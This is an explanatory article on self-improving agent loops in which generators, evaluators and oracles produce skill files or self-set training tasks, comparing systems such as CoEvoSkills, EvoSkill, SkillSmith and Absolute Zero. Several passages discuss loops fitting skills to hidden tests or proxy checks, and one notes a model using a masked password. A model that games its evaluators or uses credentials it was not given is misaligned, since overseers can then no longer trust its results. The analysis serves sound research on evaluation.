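# Generate-and-evaluate loops for autonomous skill acquisition in self-improving agents

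## What is a generate-and-evaluate loop, and what counts as a new skill?

A generate-and-evaluate loop lets an AI system add to its own abilities through practice. One part of the system, the generator, produces a candidate, which can be a written procedure, a practice task or an answer. Another part, the evaluator, judges it. The system stores the candidates that pass and uses them to shape the next round, and it revises or discards the rest. People design the loop, but they don't have to write the procedures or mark the answers.

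Language-model agents run these loops. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when it can also open files, run code, read the result and choose a next step. Software called the harness makes this possible by giving the model tools, running the commands it writes and loading stored skills. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of this software, treats the agent as the model and harness together, because a better memory or stricter permissions can make an agent more reliable without changing the model. What an agent learns can therefore be stored in files that the harness manages or in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

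The evaluator can be a program, a test suite, a vote among several answers or another model, and it doesn't have to be an agent. Some loops also split the generator into a proposer (some papers say "challenger") that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them.

### An example from start to finish

In an invented example, a shop exports its orders to a spreadsheet every month. The March file has 1,200 rows, 40 of them exact copies of other rows, and its dates come in two formats. An agent acting as the generator writes a one-page procedure, with a script attached, for putting all dates into one format and then deleting any row whose order number has already appeared. It runs the script and gets a tidy file of 1,131 rows.

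A second agent, the evaluator, receives the instructions, the original export and the cleaned file, but not the generator's reasoning. It writes its own tests, which require that every date follow one format, that no two rows match exactly, and that the file have 1,160 rows (the original 1,200 minus the 40 copies). The cleaned file is 29 rows short. The evaluator compares the two files and reports that all 29 missing rows are refunds, which have the same order number as the purchase they reverse. The generator changes the script to delete a row only when every column matches and runs it again, and the new file passes. The harness saves the procedure and script as a skill file, with a name and a line on when to use it. The file goes into the skill library, the collection from which agents retrieve skills. In April another agent is given a new export, finds the skill in the library and loads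 it.

Suppose instead that the evaluator had tested whether any order number appears twice. The faulty script would pass that test and lose the refunds every month from then on. Tests that the loop writes for itself are a proxy evaluator, a stand-in for what the shop wants. An oracle is a trusted check that the loop did not write, such as a copy of the March file that the bookkeeper cleaned by hand. Without an oracle, a loop may have to treat an unconfirmed answer as correct, which makes that answer a pseudo-label. Undetected errors can accumulate as later rounds build on them, causing drift, a round-by-round movement of the loop's output away from what its designers wanted.

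### A better answer is not yet a skill

Cleaning the March file well is not the same as learning to clean files. An agent can draft, check and redraft an answer until it is excellent, and then begin the next task exactly where it began the last one. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, express what is missing as an update rule:

Π<sub>j+1</sub> = f(Π<sub>j</sub>, τ<sub>j</sub>, r<sub>j</sub>)

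Π<sub>j</sub> is the agent at task j, including its model, stored text, tools and control flow. τ<sub>j</sub> is the record of what it did on that task, r<sub>j</sub> is the feedback it received, and f is the learning method that uses all three to produce the agent for the next task. The survey's definition requires the update to persist and to change later behaviour. Changing the weights does not guarantee this. One method in the survey finds a question the model is unsure about, generates a similar training example, adjusts the weights to answer the question and then resets them. The answer may improve, but the update does not carry over to later tasks.

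*SoK*, a review of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies (the file is an order export), π is the procedure itself, T is the condition for stopping (all checks pass), and R is the interface through which an agent calls it (a name, inputs and outputs). On this definition, a tool is smaller than a skill because it is a single operation with no decisions inside it. A plan serves only one session, and a memory of last month's cleaning records what happened rather than how to act. The definition fits skills stored as files well, but it fits trained abilities less well because an ability inside the weights has no name to call. Work on self-training needs a wider definition, in which a skill is any reusable ability that outlasts the task that produced it, whether it is stored in files or in changed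 weights.

Saving a skill can even make an agent perform worse. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, studied skills that agents had extracted from finished tasks. Skills that covered a whole task mostly lowered the agent's later performance below what it achieved with no memory at all, while skills that covered one subtask raised it on average. In the shop example, "tell refunds from duplicates" is therefore a better skill to store than "clean the March export". The only way to find out whether a skill helps is to try it on a held-out task, one that played no part in producing or selecting it. A skill learned from the March export therefore has to be tested on a different export, such as April's.

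A loop that passes this test has acquired a skill, which is a smaller achievement than getting better at acquiring skills. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for gains that strengthen a system's capacity to produce further gains. The survey finds that systems can retain useful changes, but have improved how they produce further changes only in limited settings.

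### Files or weights

Developers could instead put the shop's procedure into the model's weights by collecting successful runs and training the model to reproduce the same actions without the file in its context.

Neither option is clearly cheaper. Writing a file needs no training run, but the agent has to read the text whenever it uses it, and *LatentSkill* (2026) notes that some harnesses insert the same skill text again at every step of a long task. But an agent with a good procedure does not have to work one out. In the experiments of *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), stored skills reduced the total text that agents processed, which lowered the running cost.

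A file also has no effect until an agent opens it. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,352,057 records of real agent sessions and found that the agent successfully loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2% of them. Many of the other sessions presumably needed no skill, so the figure overstates how often useful skills went unused. The rate was still low enough for the team to try moving general procedures, such as systematic debugging, into the model's weights. They took successful sessions, removed the loading step and the skill's text, kept the actions that followed, and trained two models on the result.

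Some skills have to stay in files because they contain information no model could have, such as details of a company's private interfaces. Training on the edited sessions alone had the side effect of making both models call these skills less often. In cases that needed one, the smaller model's rate fell from 50.0% to 13.2% and the larger model's from 65.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers added one unedited session for every four edited ones, both models returned to about their old rates. With the full recipe, average quality scores on a five-point scale rose clearly for the smaller model (by 1.00) and slightly for the larger one (by 0.22). Another language model assigned these scores from short continuations of recorded sessions, not finished jobs.

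Skills stored in files are much easier to inspect than skills stored in a model's weights. Zhou and colleagues explain that abilities in the weights are fast and compact to use, but an auditor cannot locate a particular one, and correcting it risks disturbing others. The shop's bookkeeper can open the skill file, read the rule about refunds and fix it. Anthropic makes a similar case for plain files in *Building agents with Skills*, saying that people can version, store and share them with tools they already have.

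Skills stored as text files are also usually easier to transfer between models than skills stored as weights, because weights trained for one model do not fit another with a different architecture. In *SkillFM* (2026), a generator trained on one model's experience wrote skills that raised the scores of GPT, Llama and Mistral models by 21 to 43 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 35 to 44 points when six other models used skill files written by Claude Opus 4.6.

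The exceptions depend on what a file contains. In *WikiSkill* (2026), mathematics skills from two smaller models raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's score from 33.0% to 67.5% and 73.9%. Other skills in the study contained workarounds for quirks of the model that wrote them, and these lowered the performance of the models that received them. Drawing on several models' experience seems to help. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, skills from a mixture of models reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from any single model.

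*LatentSkill* describes an intermediate option that converts a skill's text into a small add-on set of weights, which the harness attaches when needed. The model then doesn't have to reread the text each time it uses the skill, but the skill is no longer in a form people can read.

### Offline cycles and live learning

Loops also differ in when they learn. Gao and colleagues separate learning during a task, which is aimed at the current problem, from learning between tasks, which is aimed at future ones. For a loop that acquires skills, the main practical difference is whether a user is waiting. An offline cycle is one round of generating, evaluating and updating that runs apart from live work. The spreadsheet loop is offline if the agent practises overnight on old exports, and live if it rewrites its procedure while the bookkeeper waits.

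Live learning has real tasks and real reactions to learn from, but little time, and its mistakes affect real people. An offline cycle can go through hundreds of failed attempts, look for patterns across many tasks, and hold back a new skill until it passes its tests. But the loop must invent its practice material or take it from old records, and that material may not resemble the work to come. Many systems combine live and offline learning. Liu and colleagues, for instance, gathered records from live sessions and trained on them afterwards.

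### Where the loops came from

Many loops that store gains in the weights use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it does. The model, called the "policy", gives each possible next action a probability. It acts, and the training program returns a number, the reward. The program then shifts the weights so that actions which led to more reward than usual become more probable and the others less so. Nobody shows the model the right action, so all its information about success comes from the reward formula. A loop therefore tends to teach whichever behaviour the formula scores highest.

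Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, built an early proposer and solver on such a formula. Two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling one agent in a simulated world. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes time t<sub>A</sub> and Bob takes t<sub>B</sub>, their rewards are

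R<sub>B</sub> = −γt<sub>B</sub>  and  R<sub>A</sub> = γ max(0, t<sub>B</sub> − t<sub>A</sub>),

where γ is a scaling constant. Let γ be 0.1 and let an episode last at most 30 steps. A task that takes Alice 5 steps and Bob 12 pays Alice 0.7 and costs Bob 1.2. If Bob fails, the formula charges Bob with all the steps that were left, so an impossible 5-step task pays Alice 2.0 but an impossible 14-step task pays only 0.2. A task that Bob finishes as fast as Alice pays Alice nothing. The best strategy for Alice is therefore to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, and as Bob improves, the tasks get harder without anyone planning a syllabus.

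The effect appeared in a toy corridor of 25 positions. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back because it never set a long journey, while a trained Alice kept extending the range. But the scheme needed a world that the agent could reverse or reset, and a task could only be a state to reach. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) still used it for robots. For language models, proposers that write tasks as text or code have replaced it. In the Self-Challenging Agent, which Gao and colleagues describe, one model alternates between writing tasks in code and solving them, then trains on its successes. Absolute Zero also trains a model on coding problems that the model itself writes.

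The skill library comes from a different source, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-4 play the building game Minecraft by writing programs, without changing the model's weights. In response to separate prompts, GPT-4 proposed a suitable next task and wrote a program to carry it out. The harness ran the program and returned any errors, and a separate GPT-4 critic then judged whether the task was done. If the critic approved, the harness stored the program in the library with a description of what it did. For each new task, the harness retrieved the five most relevant programs.

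Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the comparison agents. Removing the critic cut that number by 73%, more than removing any other source of feedback did. In a new world, Voyager solved four unfamiliar tasks in 18 to 21 rounds on average with its library, and in 26 to 36 without it. Another agent, AutoGPT, solved none of the four tasks on its own, but solved three of them at least once with Voyager's library. Each of these comparisons is based on three attempts. The critic made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence of a dead spider, and the task-setter sometimes asked for a copper sword, which does not exist in the game.

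Voyager's skills were single functions for one game, while later skills are packages of several files for office and engineering work. The common format dates from October 2025, when Anthropic published *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). A skill in this format is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. At first, the agent sees only the name and description of each installed skill, so a large library adds little to the text the model has to process at once. If a task seems to match a skill, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md, and from there it can open further files or run scripts without reading their code. Anthropic made the format an open standard on 18 December 2025. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among its adopters and noted that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation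 for Codex, its coding agent.

The format has lasted. People originally wrote the folders by hand, but agents can now write them too. In the 2025 post, Anthropic said it hoped agents would one day "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". By April 2026, Zhang and colleagues had a loop that did this, with one agent writing the folder and a second, isolated agent writing the tests.

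## How does a loop write and test a skill file?

Zhang and colleagues' loop, CoEvoSkills, takes one task and produces a skill for it. Its generator and evaluator (called the "surrogate verifier" in the paper) run on the same model but in separate sessions. The oracle is a set of hidden tests that came with the task.

### From first draft to finished skill

The generator starts with the task's instructions, some background documents such as reference manuals, and Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill with general advice on writing skills. It looks through the available files and software, then drafts a folder with a SKILL.md and a set of small Python functions. It must then carry out the task by calling those functions. If something breaks, the prompt requires it to repair the function and run everything again rather than edit the output by hand. Without this rule, an agent could finish the task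 by improvising and leave behind a skill that doesn't work.

The evaluator receives the instructions, the input data, the background documents and the files that the generator produced. It does not receive the skill or the generator's reasoning. It writes a set of tests V, each a short piece of code that checks one property of the output. The share of tests that pass is the proxy reward:

R̃(y, V) = (1/|V|) Σ<sub>k</sub> 1[e<sub>k</sub>(y)]

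Here y is the output, |V| is the number of tests, and 1[e<sub>k</sub>(y)] equals 1 if test k passes and 0 if it fails. A skill whose output passes 12 of 15 tests has a proxy reward of 0.8.

If the reward is below 1, the evaluator writes a diagnosis that lists the failed tests, the likely cause and a suggested fix. The generator then revises the skill and runs it again. The tests stay the same during these repairs. Once the skill passes them all, an agent runs it again in a clean environment and the oracle checks the result.

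The loop ends if the oracle passes the skill. Otherwise, the generator receives only a fail result. The evaluator must then write harder tests from the same inputs, the current output and its own earlier tests, with no information about what the oracle found wrong. The loop allows five oracle rounds and 15 repairs per task, and it also stops when the generator has used 70% of its context window. If no version has passed by then, the harness keeps the one with the highest oracle score. On average, a task needed 4.1 rounds of checking, 2.4 of which reached the oracle.

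### How one skill developed

The paper's appendix describes how the loop handled an astronomy task. The agent had to work out a planet's orbital period, in days to five decimal places, from measurements of its star's brightness, which dips slightly whenever the planet passes in front of the star. The oracle's four tests checked the accuracy of the period, the format of the answer, its precision, and whether the agent had mistaken a multiple or fraction of the period for the period itself.

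The first version of the skill failed all 15 of the evaluator's tests. The second passed all 15, but the harness held it back until the generator had completed a checklist of required steps. The skill then passed three of the oracle's four tests. The evaluator had accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate, which for a period of 3.24 days is about 47 minutes either way. The oracle required a match to the fifth decimal place, or about one second.

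The evaluator increased its tests to 20. The third version of the skill passed them all, but again passed only three of the oracle's four. Until then, the generator had been adjusting a method that searches for box-shaped dips in brightness. It now switched to a method that models the real shape of a transit, and added a second, finer search around the best candidate and a check for halved and doubled periods. The new version failed 3 of the evaluator's 22 tests. At least one failure was a false alarm, because the evaluator was still using box-shaped dips and its answer of 3.24158 days was less accurate than the skill's 3.24156. In the next round, the skill passed all 22 tests and all four of the oracle's.

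The finished skill has 64 lines of instructions and 142 lines of Python. A new agent that loaded it solved the task in all five trials. The benchmark's five human-written skills for the same task have 1,096 lines of text and no code. They present three search methods as equal alternatives, whereas the loop's skill prescribes the one that worked.

Without the oracle's feedback, Zhang and colleagues write, the agent "would have continued tuning BLS parameters indefinitely" (BLS is the search for box-shaped dips). It is less clear how much the generator learned from the oracle. In describing the method, they say the generator receives only a pass or a fail, but in the appendix they attribute the change of method to "repeated 75%" scores.

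### Results on 85 tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the loop on 85 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks with automatic tests. A task counts as passed only if all its tests pass. Averaged over five runs, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30.6% of the tasks with no skill, 53.5% with the benchmark's human-written skills and 71.1% with the skills from the loop.

Other ways of having the model write its own skills achieved little. The agent's pass rate was 32.0% when it wrote skills in a single pass before starting the task, and 30.7% when it did so with a more structured prompt. Anthropic's skill-creator, modified to draft, test and revise without a person, reached 34.1%.

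The loop's first drafts, before any checking, left the pass rate about where it was with no skill. The rate rose to 44% by the second round, 63% in the third, which was higher than with the human-written skills, and 75% by the fifth. The paper does not explain why the fifth-round figure is about four points above the main result.

Among the six other models that improved with Claude Opus 4.6's skills, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 20.0% to 63.1%, and Mistral Large 3, the weakest, went from 4.9% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% with Opus 4.6's skills and 69.8% with skills from its own run of the loop, so skills seem to work slightly better for the model that wrote them. Because these tests changed the model but not the tasks, they show that the skills are not specific to one model, but they do not rule out skills that are very closely fitted to a single task.

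### Do agents write better skills than people?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "agents can create better skills than humans". They argue that people write procedures that make sense to people, and that an agent discovers what it needs by practising with its own skills. The loop's skills beat the human-written ones in 9 of 11 professional fields, and in natural science the human-written skills lowered the agent's pass rate.

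But the comparison was uneven. The loop could submit each skill up to five times to the tests that would later score it, while the human-written skills were used as the benchmark supplied them and skill-creator had only the tests it made for itself. The paper's abstract accurately says that the evaluator gives its feedback "without access to ground-truth test content", since the loop never received the contents of the hidden tests. But it did receive their results, which are enough to steer a skill towards what one particular set of tests requires. For example, the astronomy skill acquired its finer search only after the oracle had rejected two earlier versions.

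The loop also kept some skills that had passed by luck. For 75 of the 85 tasks (88%), a skill reached a perfect oracle score at some point during learning, but the finished skills had a pass rate of only 71.1% in fresh runs. An agent using the same skill can pass one run and fail the next, so a loop that stops at the first pass will sometimes stop too early. The main result comes from the fresh runs, so this luck does not inflate it, although a close fit between the skill and the tests could.

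The paper's ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time, answer part of the objection:

| Setting | Background documents | Evaluator's diagnoses | Oracle rounds | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | No | No | None | 30.6% |
| Documents only | Yes | No | None | 42.4% |
| Loop without evaluator | Yes | No | Up to 5 | 41.1% |
| Full loop | Yes | Yes | Up to 5 | 71.1% |

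The background documents alone account for 11.8 of the 40.5 points that separate the full loop from the agent with no skill. Adding the oracle's verdicts without the evaluator's diagnoses brought no further gain. The two middle rows are single runs, so the 1.3-point difference between them means little. The loop's success therefore depended on the evaluator's diagnoses, not simply on resubmitting skills until one passed.

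The paper lacks the run that would settle the matter, one with the evaluator but without the oracle. In the full loop, the oracle's verdict also determines when the evaluator must write harder tests, when the loop stops and which version it keeps. The oracle may therefore contribute much more when combined with the diagnoses than it did alone. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop that learned without any oracle signal. That loop reached 43.6% on the same benchmark with the same model, just below the 44.5% that *OPENSKILL* reported for human-written skills. The two loops differ in other ways, so the gap between 71.1% and 43.6% does not measure the oracle's contribution.

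The evidence supports a narrower claim, that an agent with good diagnoses and a few verdicts from the final tests can write a skill that beats an unrevised human one on the same task. A fairer comparison would give the human authors the same five verdicts, or score both sets of skills on new tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) shows how to test skills on new tasks. It set aside a fixed group of tasks before learning began, froze the agent's skills during each test, and used nothing from the tests for learning.

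### Loops that keep their test tasks separate

*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) divides its questions into training, validation and test sets before the loop starts, and uses the test set only at the end. An executor agent attempts the training questions. A second agent, the proposer, compares the failed attempts with the correct answers and suggests a new skill or a change to an old one. A third agent, the skill-builder, turns the suggestion into a skill folder. The harness then scores the executor with its new skill on the validation questions, whose answers are also known. It keeps a short list of the best versions so far, and adds a new one if there is room or if it beats the weakest on the list. The proposer can consult a log of earlier suggestions and their scores, which helps it avoid repeating failures.

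Zhang and colleagues criticise this design because it needs known answers, which many real jobs lack. The criticism is fair, but it partly applies to their own loop, which needs a trusted pass-or-fail result for every task. EvoSkill's final scores are also easier to interpret because no test question influenced the skills.

On OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about some 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 60.6% to 65.8% after the loop learned from 24 training questions. With 36 training questions, it scored 64.5%. Merging the skills from separate runs raised the score to 67.9%, or 68.1% according to the paper's table. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, its score rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

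One of the SealQA skills is an instruction to try several readings of an ambiguous term and check at least three independent sources before answering. The researchers gave this skill, unedited, to an agent working on a different benchmark, BrowseComp, and the score rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, though that is a gain of only about seven questions out of 128. CoEvoSkills offers no comparable evidence that a skill helps on new tasks. The researchers ran each OfficeQA configuration only once, and the OfficeQA validation set had just 17 questions, so one lucky answer could move a candidate's score by almost six points.

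*SkillSmith* (Jiang, Xie and Tang, 2026) also separated training tasks from test tasks, but divided the work between a large model and a small one. A small model running on the user's own device keeps private data there and avoids cloud fees for each call, but it has less knowledge of the software it has to operate. The researchers attributed 33 of the 36 failures they examined in one such model, Qwen3.6-27B, to missing knowledge of this kind. In one case, the screen showed a password as asterisks. The small model treated the password as unavailable and searched notes and emails for it, while a cloud model used the real password, which the program still held.

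SkillSmith therefore has Claude Opus 4.7, running in the cloud, write skills for the small model, whose weights do not change. The cloud model first attempts the training tasks itself, sees whether each attempt succeeded, and writes a report on it. It then groups the reports, extracts the recurring lessons, and merges them into a manual of at most 400 lines with separate reference files.

The small model then attempts the training tasks with this skill. The cloud model studies the failures and sorts them by cause. The small model may have failed to open the right reference file, followed wrong or incomplete instructions, made a careless mistake, or met a problem that no written instruction could solve. The cloud model edits the skill to address these causes, within the length limit so that the file does not grow with every failure. After up to five rounds, the harness keeps the version with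 the best pass rate on the training tasks.

On the test tasks, the small model's pass rate with a skill rose from 36.3% to 78.6% on the normal level of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, and from 28.1% to 74.9% on the harder level. On WorkBench, which covers office work, it rose from 51.1% to 89.0%. The large model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 94.0%, 85.6% and 73.7% on the three sets without the skill. The small model with a skill therefore outscored the large one on office tasks, though the large one might have improved with the skill as well.

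Most of SkillSmith's gain came from the first version of the skill, which raised the small model to 66.3%, 71.6% and 87.8%. Revision then added 12.3, 3.3 and 1.2 points. In CoEvoSkills, the first drafts added almost nothing and the revisions produced the gain. The likely reason is that SkillSmith's cloud model attempts about 200 tasks and receives the verdicts before it writes the skill, whereas the CoEvoSkills generator writes its first draft before it receives any verdict.

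Producing the skill cost about $88 in cloud fees for AppWorld and $77 for WorkBench. The researchers estimate that using the cloud model directly would have cost more than that after roughly 560 AppWorld tasks or 1,400 WorkBench tasks. The privacy benefit covers only live use, because the training tasks and the small model's failures on them go to the cloud during learning. A developer would therefore have to choose training tasks without private data.

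### Checking a skill before it enters the library

In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent can decide mid-task that it needs a new skill. It states what the skill should do, and the system generates the skill's folder, evaluates it and, if it passes, registers it in the library. If the folder includes tests, the skill must pass them before it enters the library. Otherwise, the system relies on weaker evidence, such as whether the skill runs without errors and matches what happened in the original run. After registration, the agent can attach notes to each skill about problems it has encountered, and it sees them the next time it loads the skill.

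In practice, almost all skills went through only the weaker check. Only 8% of the 50 skill packages that the researchers examined contained any tests, and 90% consisted of a SKILL.md alone. The requirement to pass tests is therefore little evidence of how well most of the library works.

In the SkillsBench experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.5 first attempted 75 tasks without skills, and the system turned successful runs into skills where it could. The agent then retried the tasks with those skills. It obtained a usable skill for 47 tasks, on which it scored 74.9% with no skill, 81.2% with human-written skills and 85.2% with its own.

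The order changes across all 75 tasks. The agent scored 47.0% with no skill, 53.4% with its own skills and 59.7% with human-written ones, where a task without a self-made skill counted as zero. This rule did not lower the agent's score, because the reported averages imply that it also scored zero on those 28 tasks when it had no skills. They also imply that human-written skills raised its score on them to about 24%. The loop could refine what the agent sometimes managed already, but it had no successful runs to learn from on the 28 tasks, whereas human authors could supply knowledge that the agent lacked.

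The gap was wider on a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, where the agent scored 43% with no skill, 48% with skills it wrote itself and 72% with human-written skills. These results weaken the general claim that agents write better skills than people, at least for loops that depend on the agent's own successes.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their main test may overstate the gains, because each skill came from one successful run and they tested it on the same task. They checked for cheating and found no expected answers in the skills, but some skills contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run. In a task to control a heating and cooling system, the skill recorded a tuning procedure that had worked once. In new runs with slightly different calibration data, the procedure sometimes produced unstable settings, and the agent's score fell from 80% without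 the skill to 20% with it. A second successful run on different data might have exposed the weakness before the skill entered the library.

The skills worked in another agent, Hermes, which runs on the same model but has a different harness. Its score rose from 37.2% to 51.9% with the MUSE-Autoskill library, compared with 48.0% with human-written skills. Creating a skill took about 364,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and each use saved about 139,000 compared with the human-written skills, so after about three uses, a skill had saved more tokens than it took to create.

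### What the evaluator may see

CoEvoSkills hides the skill from its evaluator to reduce confirmation bias. An evaluator that reads the generator's code and reasoning may accept the generator's assumptions and test whether the code does what the generator intended, rather than whether it completes the task. In the shop example, reading the generator's rule about order numbers could have led the evaluator to write the test that misses the lost refunds.

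An evaluator that sees the output but not the skill cannot distinguish a script that calculates the answer from one that has the answer for this particular file written into it. The separation is also incomplete, because the CoEvoSkills evaluator writes its first tests after it has seen the first output, and a plausible mistake there could influence what it checks. Zhang and colleagues did not test the separation by itself. Their ablation removes the whole evaluator, so it shows that the diagnoses matter but not whether hiding the skill improved them.

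CoEvoSkills also hides the oracle's tests from both agents so that neither can tailor its work to them. The evaluator therefore has to guess how strict the real requirements are. In the astronomy task, its first guess was far too lenient, and later it rejected a correct answer because its own estimate was slightly off.

EvoSkill's proposer, by contrast, sees the correct answers, because comparing a wrong answer with the right one is a quick way to find where an attempt failed. Alzubi and colleagues intend these answers to stay out of the skills. If one slipped through, it would help only with the training question it came from. It would not raise the skill's score on the validation questions, so the selection step does not reward storing answers.

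*SkillLift* (Kang and Wen, 2026) reverses a different part of the CoEvoSkills design by having its evaluator read the skill without seeing any output. This is meant to save tokens, because every oracle verdict requires an agent to carry out the whole task. In a pilot study on ten tasks, these runs used far more tokens than the rest of the loop. The evaluator instead scores the skill's text against a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no questions, in a single model call, so the generator can try many revisions without running any of them.

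A rubric can give high scores to skills that read well but work badly, so SkillLift periodically checks the rubric against the oracle. The oracle tests three new skills, and the harness checks whether the oracle and the rubric rank those three and the previous best skill in the same order. If they don't, a model revises the rubric by adding, removing or reweighting questions. Only the oracle determines which skill is kept each round, so a poor rubric wastes effort but cannot cause a bad skill to be chosen over a better one that the oracle has tested. Kang and Wen report that SkillLift reached its target performance with 40% to 70% fewer tokens than competing loops.

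## How does a loop set its own tasks and train on them?

The loops for writing skill files all began with tasks that someone else had supplied, and a way to score them. Loops with a proposer and a solver can write their own tasks, so they don't need a large collection of human-written problems. They use reinforcement learning to store the gains in the model's weights. But a proposer can easily write tasks that are impossible, ambiguous or too easy to teach the solver anything, and the loop also needs a way to check answers.

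### Absolute Zero: one model and a Python executor

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) trained one language model as both proposer and solver. Every task comes from a triple (p, i, o), where p is a short Python program, i is an input and o is the program's output for i. For example, if p removes duplicates from a list and sorts it, the input [3, 1, 3, 2] gives the output [1, 2, 3]. There are three kinds of task, and each hides a different part of the triple.

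- **Deduction** hides the output. The solver sees the program and [3, 1, 3, 2], and must work out [1, 2, 3].
- **Abduction** hides the input. The solver sees the program and [1, 2, 3], and must find an input that produces it. Since [2, 1, 3] would do just as well as the original, the checker runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs.
- **Induction** hides the program. The solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and must write a program that fits them. The checker also tries the program on pairs that the solver has not seen, so code that merely lists the known answers fails.

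For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes the program and the input, and an executor (software that runs Python code) computes the output. The answer key therefore does not depend on the model's own reasoning. For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and a description, and the executor again computes the outputs.

The executor also checks the task. The program must run without errors and return something, use no software packages from a list of risky ones, and give the same output when run twice. Triples that pass go into a store. When the proposer writes a new deduction or abduction task, its prompt includes a few earlier triples and an instruction to produce something different. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

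These checks matter as much as the answer key. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a similar loop to predict program outputs, with and without the rule that a program must run and give the same output twice. With the rule, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three combinations of rewards they tried. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations they tried, including two that scored the solver against real program outputs. The training pool had filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so even running a program did not give a stable right answer.

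The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r<sub>propose</sub> = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right. The full formula also gives −0.5 for a wrong but properly formatted answer and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that fails the executor's checks counts as badly formatted.

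The training program then compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, using six averages for the two roles and three kinds of task. Without this step, a proposer reward of 0.5 might look poor beside a solver reward of 1, although 0.5 could be a good result for a proposer. Updates for both roles change the same weights.

### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written coding and mathematics problems that the models had not trained on. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores. A "3B" model has about three billion weights.

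| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 (+5.7) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 (+10.2) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 (+13.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 (+3.2) |

The larger Qwen models gained more overall because they improved more in mathematics, while coding gains hardly varied with size. Llama gained least. It started from a much lower baseline and sometimes produced alarming reasoning after training.

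The improvement in mathematics is surprising because every training task was about code. Zhao and colleagues report that the 7B coding model gained 15.2 points, compared with an average of 0.65 for models that other teams had trained on human-written coding problems. That comparison overstates Absolute Zero's advantage because four of the six other models started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, which left less room to improve. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2, so the transfer from code to mathematics looks real.

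The 7B coding model had the best overall average in the comparison, at 50.4 against 48.6 for the next best. In mathematics alone, however, it scored 39.1, while three of the four models trained on human-written mathematics problems scored 41.6 to 45.8. Training on self-set tasks therefore did not make those problems unnecessary.

The variety of tasks also contributed. For the general-purpose 7B model, training on all three kinds of task gave an overall score of 46.8, while training on deduction alone gave 43.3. Hiding the earlier triples from the proposer lowered the score to 43.8, possibly because its tasks became less varied.

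### R-Zero: a vote instead of an answer key

An executor can check what a program returns, but it cannot grade answers to most questions written in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of one base model, one as a proposer that writes competition-style mathematics questions and the other as a solver that answers them. It replaces the executor with a vote among the solver's own answers.

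Each round has three stages. In the first, the solver stays fixed while the proposer learns. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for repetition. The penalty equals the share of the batch that belongs to the same group of similarly worded questions. If 32 of 128 questions are close variants of one another, each loses 0.25, although no reward can fall below zero.

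In the second stage, the proposer stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions. The loop keeps only those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the pseudo-label. In the third stage, the solver trains on these questions and receives a reward of 1 for giving the pseudo-label and 0 for any other answer. The next round begins with the improved solver.

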